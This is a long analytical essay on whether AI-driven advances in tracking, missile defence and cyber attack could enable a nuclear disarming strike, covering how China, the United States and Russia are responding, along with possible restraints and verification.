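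In the scenario, the leading country uses AI to develop weapons much faster than its opponent can respond. Within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead, it has satellites that search for launchers and submarines, more accurate missiles and a large missile defence. It then attacks by surprise in peacetime, when the opponent's bombers are at their bases, its mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few of its submarines are at sea. Missiles from submarines near the opponent's coast arrive in under ten minutes, but Pimpale thinks the opponent's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. Precise missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so make the attack easier for a government to contemplate.

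In a surprise attack, the attacker does not have to hunt for dispersed launchers, but still has to deal with the submarines at sea and any missiles the opponent launches in time. For this, Pimpale's argument relies on thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit. He puts the chance of a hit at 55 percent for each of the 44 interceptors that now defend the American homeland.

The opening attack might need more warheads than the United States has deployed. Pimpale builds on a 2006 calculation by Lieber and Press, in which a surprise American attack on Russia used 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points. The United States has roughly 1,670 strategic warheads deployed today. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed. The United States could also load more warheads onto its missiles, but Russia might notice.

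Bracken also expects mobile weapons to become vulnerable, but his argument relies on combining existing data rather than on automated research. In 2020 he compared the hunt for missiles to Uber, which combined a phone network, digital maps and online payment. He expected rapid progress because companies were already developing most of the components for civilian customers. He thought better tracking, combined with cyber attack, could make a first strike a plausible threat for the first time since the 1980s.

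Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, says that AI and other technologies already make it possible to track and destroy moving targets. His example is the phone apps of American car insurers, which record how customers drive and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. But customers install these apps to get a discount, while a missile crew has good reason to leave its phones behind, so the example shows what software can do with plentiful data but not how an attacker would get that data. Bracken also says that no technical advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find something better. An attacker would therefore have to strike while it still had the advantage.

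### How much cheaper the weapons would have to be

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an AI Frontiers article, Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has protected nuclear forces. An attacker has to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks a country with much cheaper engineering could afford to work on all of these at once.

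He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles has the cost advantage. That advantage shifts to the side with the interceptors if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same.

That example needs a hundredfold cost reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. With a tenfold reduction, the interceptor and the missile would cost the same.

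Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve by automating desk work. Pimpale finds from company accounts that Rocket Lab and Firefly, two rocket companies, spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent covers production and launches, including materials, welding and assembly. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require the companies to cut production costs by 68 to 80 percent.

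Some of that may be possible, because suppliers' prices also cover their own research. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. But a programme that built 100,000 interceptors would already spread those costs over many units, so AI could save less on each one.

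### Three ways to prevent retaliation

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear forces will probably remain able to retaliate. In Rodriguez's interview with them, recorded in November 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Lalwani says an attacker could take that ability away by destroying the whole arsenal, disabling the command system so that launch orders do not get through, or intercepting the missiles fired in reply.

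An attacker has to find every submarine and launcher at about the same moment to destroy the arsenal. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could pick out faint signals from thousands of sensors and greatly reduce the area to search. He also thinks AI is well suited to recognising launchers in satellite images. But the sea still limits what sensors can detect, and defenders can respond with simple measures such as hanging nets over roads or driving their launchers faster.

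Nuclear command systems are vulnerable in places but have many backups. The American one consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would probably need lasting access to the opponent's networks, and an opponent who discovered the intrusion could mistake it for the start of a war. Even a completely successful cyber attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia's Perimeter system can reportedly pass launch authority to officers in a bunker.

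Pimpale largely agrees that such attacks would delay a launch rather than prevent it, and guesses that killing the leaders would add about ten minutes. Buried cables could keep silos in contact, but communication with submarines is more vulnerable because the ground stations that transmit to them are large and easy to hit. Aircraft would take over, but they transmit at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts from the ground, so an attacker might be able to jam them. A ten-minute delay could give an attacker time to destroy the silos, but it would make little difference to a hidden submarine unless the attacker found it in the meantime.

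Missile defence is at an economic disadvantage because decoys usually cost less than interceptors. The opponent can also fire from unexpected directions, or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data used to train the defender's AI. If the interceptors are in orbit, most of them will be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that predicts AI will transform warfare, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors. At that rate, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles accelerated faster. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences.

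Judging the three methods separately understates the danger, because an attacker would combine them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says an attack is unlikely to be able to destroy everything, but could plausibly destroy enough for defences to stop the rest. Winter-Levy also allows that AI might invent a method nobody has thought of, though neither he nor Pimpale can estimate how likely that is.

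### Why AI may help the hider

Geist has since argued in a 2023 book that AI will do more to hide nuclear weapons than to expose them. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and gives two reasons why more sensors and faster computers may not produce a reliable picture of an opponent's forces.

Some of the data an attacker uses to locate mobile missiles and submarines will be false. To decide which reports to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the opponent deceives, which the reports themselves may not provide. Adding sensors that the same decoy can fool only makes the attacker more confident in a false report.

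Combining reports can also require an enormous amount of computation. If satellites have found 50 vehicles, each of which may or may not be a launcher, there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about a million billion, and every additional vehicle doubles the number. The number of combinations matters only when the judgement about one vehicle affects the judgement about another, for example because a launcher seen at one bridge can't also have been at a tunnel 200 km away ten minutes earlier.

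Lin praises the argument but points out that the computational difficulty applies to the worst cases. Typical cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computation. Approximate answers are more useful on an ordinary battlefield than in a disarming strike, where correctly locating 95 of 100 launchers leaves five able to fire. The defender will also try to make the problem as hard as possible. Better algorithms could reduce the computation needed, but the attacker would still not know which reports were false.

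Geist expects states to use AI to build what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender has an advantage in using them because it knows its own forces. Lin explains that the defender can test its countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what they are.

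The defender may not know everything the attacker can measure. A fake convoy might fool radar and cameras but lack the heat or radio traffic of a real one. If the attacker's AI is years ahead, it may recognise fakes made with older AI. Geist's argument is therefore most convincing when the two sides have similar technology. Simple measures such as tunnels depend less on matching the attacker's technology.

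### Research time and building time

AI can shorten a weapons programme only if it speeds up the slow parts. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments, an example of Amdahl's law. Suppose desk research takes half of a ten-year programme, and testing and construction take the rest. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster, the programme still takes just over five years. If research takes 80 percent, the programme shrinks to about two years. Pimpale's estimate of two to five years therefore requires testing and construction to be quick as well. The US government estimates that building Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, will take three years, a figure that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous.

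Slow construction is a problem for defenders too. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If an attacker's AI found a new way to defeat submarines every few years, the defender's replacements could arrive too late.

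The defender can respond without building a new submarine. It can keep more of its existing ones at sea, send launchers out of their garrisons or build decoys, and it could do some of this within days. Each decoy helps as soon as it is in place, while the attacker's satellites and interceptors are of little use for a disarming strike until nearly all of them work.

For Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. He expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the attacker even after an overnight breakthrough. Others worry more about sudden progress. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI could create windows of opportunity for a disarming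 strike.

The outcome may depend on the opponent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not outpace China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. It makes this claim less confidently about Russia, which has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and describes the smaller nuclear powers as the most vulnerable. Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. In late 2026 the best of these models are only months behind, so Russia's disadvantage may come more from a shortage of computing power than a lack of good models.

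### Whether a lead would stay hidden

Countermeasures help only if the defender adopts them in time, and it may not know that it needs them. Winter-Levy thinks other countries might not notice if new software suddenly made the United States much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, because they would see no new satellites or ships. Bracken makes a similar point about data centres. During the Cold War, countries could count missiles in satellite images, but an image of a data centre does not show the algorithms inside, so an opponent has to rely on spies and hackers.

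Secrecy can also create false fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

Weapons and satellites are harder to hide. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, in breach of the Outer Space Treaty, but he admits that espionage could expose the plan. His scenario also requires 100,000 interceptors, which other countries would see going into orbit. An attacker that wanted to keep its lead secret would have to forgo them and destroy nearly every weapon on the ground and at sea. Building them openly would let an attacker miss a few weapons, but its opponent might respond by keeping its launchers dispersed all year, which would remove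 the advantage of surprise.

In Pimpale's alternative, the attacker builds everything in public and uses the threat to force the opponent to give in without a war. This gives the opponent time to respond, but he expects the attacker's AI to defeat each countermeasure faster than the opponent can invent the next.

Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, argues that a short-lived advantage could be enough for a disarming strike, because the attacker can wait for a moment when it knows where all the opponent's weapons are. If each day had an independent 1 percent chance of bringing such a moment, there would be a 97 percent chance of at least one in a year. But the attacker could recognise the moment only if it knew exactly how many weapons the opponent had.

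### Confidence without a rehearsal

By the *p*^*n* rule, a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers requires a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each. To be 95 percent confident that its system achieves this rate, the attacker would need about 2,800 independent trials, even if every one succeeded. The attacker can't run these trials against an opponent's real nuclear force.

Winter-Levy considers this a problem for every part of a disarming strike, including cyber attacks. The attacker could test some parts separately, trying its sensors on its own submarines, its tracking software on the opponent's routine patrols and its interceptors on its own missiles. None of these tests would show how the parts worked together against a country trying to survive.

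Simulation could make up for some of AI's lack of real experience. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI could test strategic ideas across large numbers of imagined crises, whereas scholars now have only a few real ones to study. Such tests may expose weak assumptions in a plan. But simulated launchers behave only as the designers expect, and if the opponent has a decoy that nobody thought of, running more simulations won't reveal it. Geist and Lohn point out that human planners also lack real experience, so this is not a reason to trust people more than machines.

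Missile defence would greatly reduce the accuracy a disarming strike requires. The table assumes 100 launchers with one warhead each, and defences that can stop ten warheads without fail. The last column adds a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw, such as failure to recognise an unfamiliar kind of camouflage, that lets at least 20 launchers escape.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All 100 destroyed | No more than ten survive | No more than ten survive, with risk of shared flaw |
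|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.01% | 58% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99% | 94% |
| 99% | 37% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 90% | nearly 100% | 95% |

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher and its errors are independent, defences raise its chance of escaping retaliation from 0.6 percent to 99 percent. About 60 flawless trials, instead of 2,800, would be enough to support that 95 percent figure. This is a good reason to take Pimpale's combination of attack and defence seriously, but the combination works only if no submarine escapes, since a single boat could overwhelm such defences.

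Once the chance of destroying each launcher reaches 95 percent, further accuracy hardly helps, because the shared flaw limits the chance of destroying them all. AI could make such flaws more likely. If copies of one system identified the launchers, planned the strike and ran the simulation that checked the plan, the same mistake could pass every check. Attacks that succeed or fail together can also help the attacker, as with the hypothetical sensor that finds either every submarine or none. Peacetime trials might not reveal which situation the attacker faced, because the flaw might appear only when the opponent used its wartime camouflage.

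### Acting on a machine's estimate

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported complete certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept it. Some participants in the RAND workshops were sure that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine it, and Geist and Lohn had the impression that opinions divided by age.

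Leaders could also trust a new tracking system too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. Leaders might therefore be most willing to believe a tracking system before its users have discovered its faults.

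*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on game theory, gives a formula for when a strike would seem worthwhile. If π is the probability of success, *D* the damage from retaliation after a failed strike and *I* the cost of mounting the attack, then the value of success has to be at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

If *I* is left out, a leader with a 90 percent chance of success would attack if victory were worth more than one ninth of the damage from failure. With a 99 percent chance, the threshold falls to one ninety-ninth. A leader who thought the damage from failure was a hundred times the value of victory would need a chance of success just over 99 percent.

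The formula assumes that waiting is safe. In a crisis, however, a leader might fear an attack that would do as much damage as a failed first strike. If the leader put the chance of that attack above 10 percent, striking first with a 90 percent chance of success would look better than waiting, even if victory were worth nothing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's demand for near-certainty is therefore more convincing in a calm period than in a crisis. But in a crisis the opponent would probably have sent out its launchers and more of its submarines, so a 90 percent chance would be much harder to achieve.

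## How nuclear states write about the threat and respond to it

A government that believes its nuclear weapons are becoming easier to find will act on that belief, even if no opponent could carry out a disarming strike. It may build more weapons or prepare to fire them sooner, and its rivals will react. Outsiders have to infer such beliefs from what officials and military researchers write and from what the armed forces deploy. Deployments are usually stronger evidence, because hundreds of silos cost a great deal, while a government can publish a paper just to impress foreign readers. But a government could build silos for any of several reasons.

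### What Chinese researchers fear

In November 2026 the New York Times published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to the summary in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, estimated that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

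That estimate covers only the time Americans take to decide and leaves out the time they need to find and hit a missile. In the earlier example of a launcher driving at 40 km/h, an attacker with fast analysis and planning needed about 110 warheads per launcher, assuming the president's decision took no time. Allowing 15 to 30 minutes for the decision raises the number to between 185 and 275. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds lowers it to about 120, which is still far too many.

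An attacker planning a surprise strike can also get the president's approval in advance, which removes the delay without any AI. Faster decisions would matter more in a crisis, if Chinese launchers had just begun to leave their garrisons and the United States wanted to strike before they scattered. Even then, although software might prepare the options in seconds, a president who wanted to question them would need more than 90 seconds.

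Chinese researchers may also be overrating American AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts tended to do so, sometimes citing outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their fears to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It in fact had very few, but the belief helped to justify a large American build-up.

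It is harder to say how far such papers reflect policy. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who doubts that nuclear experts have much influence on decisions under Xi Jinping, and Gregory Kulacki, who studies Chinese nuclear policy and points out that military texts need not match the leaders' views. But China restricts public discussion of nuclear weapons, so the authorities presumably tolerate the published views. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told the New York Times that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. The papers are good evidence that military researchers are worried, but weaker evidence that Xi shares their concern.

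### China's silos, warning system and submarine test

According to Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, China's government used a November 2025 white paper to accuse the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack. The government said that it was improving its early warning, its rapid response and the survivability of its nuclear forces, but it did not explain the hundreds of new silos.

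China began building its three desert silo fields, with 320 silos in all, in March 2020, and has added 30 silos in mountainous areas farther east. The desert silos stand about 3 km apart, so an attacker would need separate warheads for each. But some may not work. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, and that spring Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos and think the covers hid repairs. They also found no sign in commercial satellite pictures of widespread missile loading, although the Pentagon says China has probably filled more than 100 silos.

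Missiles in vulnerable silos are much more useful if they can be launched before an attack lands. This requires early warning, and China has been building satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and large ground radars that then track the missile. The Pentagon thinks China probably had five of these satellites by early 2025, while Cheng counts three. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China develop its warning system, and TLN (2026) also discusses this cooperation.

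China's forces have practised launching quickly too. In a November 2021 exercise, commanders told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual response is to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues note that the unit may have had conventional missiles. In December 2024 China test-fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon reads as a sign that China can launch many silo missiles rapidly.

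Analysts broadly agree about these capabilities but not about what China plans to do with them. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a basic launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting one. Kristensen and colleagues reply that China could want the same equipment to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without launching on warning alone.

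Chinese statements leave it unclear whether China would launch on warning, which means launching after confirming an enemy attack but before the warheads explode. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science described such a launch and treated it as compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control diplomat, later said that launch on warning would break that promise. The 2020 edition of the textbook dropped the description but called for high alert and rapid response. Cheng takes this to mean that China wants the option without being bound to use it.

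China is also trying to make its submarines a more credible threat. On 6 July 2026 one of them fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The navy called the launch routine training and denied aiming it at any country (Global Times, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, 2026). Analysts cited in *What does China's submarine missile test mean for its nuclear triad expansion?* (Wang, 2026) saw it as a signal to the United States and China's neighbours.

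Experts disagree about which missile it was. Kristensen and colleagues think it was probably a JL-2, an older type, flying its full range of more than 7,200 km for the first time. From waters near China, that range covers Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert interviewed in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026), believes it was the missile China paraded in September 2025, which probably has a range of over 8,000 km. In either case, the test showed that the crew could fire the missile, but it did not show that the submarine could evade American forces hunting it before launch.

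### Competing explanations of the build-up

The simplest explanation for China's build-up is that it wants to be sure it can retaliate. Fiona Cunningham, one of the scholars Cheng discusses, argues that China's aims have not changed, only its means. Li Bin, a Chinese nuclear expert, sees the build-up as a response to an American threat to strategic stability. Wu thinks China once accepted a small chance of being able to retaliate, but expected it to need better weapons just to keep that chance.

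Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, argues that Beijing fears American planners see the threat of a nuclear first strike as useful for defending Taiwan. A Chinese nuclear force that could clearly survive such a strike would make the threat less credible. That would protect China from nuclear coercion but also leave it freer to use conventional force. The United States could therefore reasonably find these weapons threatening even if China meant them only for retaliation.

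A third group of analysts explains China's build-up by status and domestic politics. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have linked it to Xi's pursuit of a dominant position in the world. Zhao thinks Xi's increasingly closed and loyal circle has reduced debate and made rapid expansion easier. These factors could coexist with a real fear of attack.

Silos seem an odd choice for China if survival was the main aim. They make more sense as a way to use up American warheads or to launch on warning. Warhead estimates give little support to the idea that China wants parity with the United States. Even the Pentagon's former projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 is less than half the current American stockpile, and the Pentagon reported slower warhead production in 2025. But China could change its target, and it has never said how many warheads its "minimum" requires.

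AI probably did not start China's nuclear build-up, but it is a more plausible reason for continuing it. China began digging its desert silos six years before the United States used Maven against Iran. However, Chinese experts were already writing in 2019 that AI could help an attacker find nuclear weapons. In 2025, experts in Shanghai predicted that AI in the American nuclear command system would lead China to make its forces more mobile and better able to penetrate defences, according to a Jamestown Foundation article from June that year.

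### American and Russian responses

The United States has the least reason to fear losing its whole force, because its submarines patrol the open ocean. It is still replacing its missile submarines, restoring nuclear capability to bombers and considering more warheads for its land-based missiles. In January 2025 President Trump also announced the Golden Dome missile defence system. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants limited nuclear options that could help manage escalation in a conventional war.

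The United States regards missile defence as a response to threats from several countries, while China tends to see it as directed at itself. Even if American officials sincerely describe Golden Dome as defensive, China still has to consider how well it would work against Chinese retaliation after an American first strike.

Russia has long combined early warning with missiles that it can launch before an attack lands. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use after reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack, or after an attack on important facilities that could disrupt its nuclear response. Russia has also continued to add missile submarines, commissioning the Borei-class *Knyaz Pozharsky* in July 2025.

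Russia's doctrine is a better guide to what Russia wants opponents to fear than to what it will do. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine attacked its bombers with drones in June 2025. But that attack barely reduced Russia's ability to retaliate, so Russia's response does not show what it would do if an enemy began sinking its missile submarines.

States sometimes expand their arsenals for reasons other than fear of a disarming strike. When President Macron announced a larger French arsenal in March 2026, his stated purpose was to strengthen the security of other European countries.

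### From fear of disarmament to early use

A government that expects better tracking to leave it with fewer launchers after a first strike may build more. Its opponent sees the larger force but not the reason for it, and may add weapons in turn. In a similar case, according to Perry World House, American concern about China's build-up, along with Russia's war in Ukraine, helped prevent an agreement to extend New START's limits on American and Russian forces.

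Building more launchers takes years, but a government can raise its alert level in days by fitting warheads and sending launchers out. It can also plan to launch on warning, but then a mistaken warning could start a nuclear war. A 2015 Carnegie Endowment discussion of China's choice identified this risk, which is greater because there is so little time to decide. The table uses assumed times of six minutes to detect an attack, confirm it and brief leaders, and another five to send the order and launch.

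| Attack | Flight time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missile from the United States | 30 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Submarine missile from 4,000 km | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Submarine missile from close in | 7 minutes | none |

The United States tries to reduce the risk of a false alarm by requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, usually heat-detecting satellites and ground-based radars. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. One sensor alone would give a false alarm about once every three years. If their errors are independent, both would give one on the same day only about once in 2,700 years.

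China may not have this safeguard. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese researchers are working on software that combines data from several sensors into a single result, and that some expect AI to filter out false alarms. Combining data can correct an error in one sensor, but an officer who sees only the result may not know whether two sensors detected missiles or the software relied on a false reading from one. The report also cites a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was missing real events, unlike among American military analysts. A system designed around that concern will tend to produce more false alarms.

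An attacker might also kill the leaders or cut their communications, so a government may authorise commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact. This makes retaliation more likely, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. North Korea went further in 2022, adopting a law under which its forces are to launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangers its nuclear command system.

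China seems unlikely to follow by delegating launch authority. Xi has repeatedly purged commanders of the missile force, and Cheng thinks he would be reluctant to let such officers launch. A Chinese military newspaper has also warned against automated retaliation, citing nuclear false alarms in 1980 and 1983. Even a leader who fears a disarming strike may therefore keep launch authority to himself if he distrusts his generals.

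The most dangerous step is using nuclear weapons before an enemy can destroy them. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might bomb DF-26 launchers to protect its bases from conventional missiles. Some of those launchers could have nuclear missiles, so Chinese leaders might think a disarming strike had begun. Chinese officials have said privately that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, according to Kristensen and colleagues. If China's leaders also believed American AI would soon find the remaining launchers, waiting for clearer evidence would seem riskier.

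### Does adaptation restore stability?

A government that has made its weapons safer from attack has less reason to use them early. Kristensen and colleagues think a larger Chinese arsenal could make leaders less worried about survival and less likely to overreact. Goldstein goes further, arguing that the build-up could make the nuclear order more stable by making every government more cautious. On this view, reaching a safer balance may require a period of fear.

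Kristensen and colleagues also point out that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit its warheads. They describe six alert stages, from day-to-day readiness to a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, China's top military authority. A force that can raise and lower its alert level does not have to stay ready to fire in peacetime. But raising it in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, which is one reason the United States prefers to keep its missiles on alert.

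The argument is strongest for tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines, which let leaders wait before deciding whether to launch. It is much weaker for silos, whose missiles must be launched before an attack hits them or be lost. A larger silo force could therefore deter a deliberate attack while making an accidental war more likely. Silos could still reduce the pressure to launch by drawing enemy warheads away from mobile missiles, but only if Chinese leaders trust the mobile missiles enough to let the silos be destroyed.

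### Restraints and how to verify them

States can adopt some restraints without an agreement. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the United States replace launch on warning with a "decide-under-attack" posture, so that the president would not have to rush to respond to a possible attack. The United States is better placed than China to do this because so many of its warheads are at sea. It would lose many silo missiles in a real attack, but it could still retaliate. Opponents could not verify the change, but the United States would benefit from a lower risk of accidental war even if they didn't believe it.

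China has proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has resisted such promises because it threatens to use nuclear weapons to protect its allies. A promise also leaves the weapons unchanged, so a government that feared a disarming strike would be unwise to rely on that promise.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That would rule out an automatic launch, but it would not stop an AI system from persuading a president to order a launch. American and Chinese experts have since urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).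 Perry World House thinks agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject. The Pentagon, however, sees no Chinese interest in arms control talks.

Limits on visible activities are easier to check. China notified the United States before its 2024 missile test in the Pacific, and other countries could then watch the launch and compare it with the notice. The limits on low-flying missile tests that Gronlund and Wright proposed would work in a similar way. Even limits on mobile launchers can be verified. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side could ask the other to display some of its mobile launchers in the open for satellites to count, after which the launchers could be moved and hidden again.

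Limits on hunting missile submarines in their bastions would address the fear more directly. In 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that both sides give up anti-submarine activity in certain parts of the Pacific. But the maritime strategy that the US Navy published that year called for attacking Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, partly to tie down the Soviet forces that protected them.

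A ban on hunting missile submarines could help even if it held only in peacetime, because attack submarines would have fewer chances to record the other side's boats and collect data to train sonar software. Both sides would probably ignore it once they were sinking each other's ships. The US Navy would also give up intelligence that it needs for a conventional war. In the South China Sea, a closed area would cover waters that other countries use and might prevent American submarines from defending Taiwan.

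The defender would have to detect a submarine built to be hard to find. Suppose its sensors have an independent 30 percent chance of detecting each intrusion. They would have a 97 percent chance of detecting at least one of ten intrusions, but a 70 percent chance of missing any single one. An agreement could therefore discourage routine patrols while giving little protection against a single intrusion to carry out an attack. To prove a violation, the defender might also have to reveal where its sensors were and what they could detect.

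Restricting AI software would be harder still, because the same program can find both conventional and nuclear launchers. Inspectors might confirm that one computer did not contain the program, but they could not prove that no copy existed elsewhere. Governments can more easily limit the satellites, submarines and missiles that an attacker would use with the software, though most of these also have conventional uses that their owners will not want to give up.
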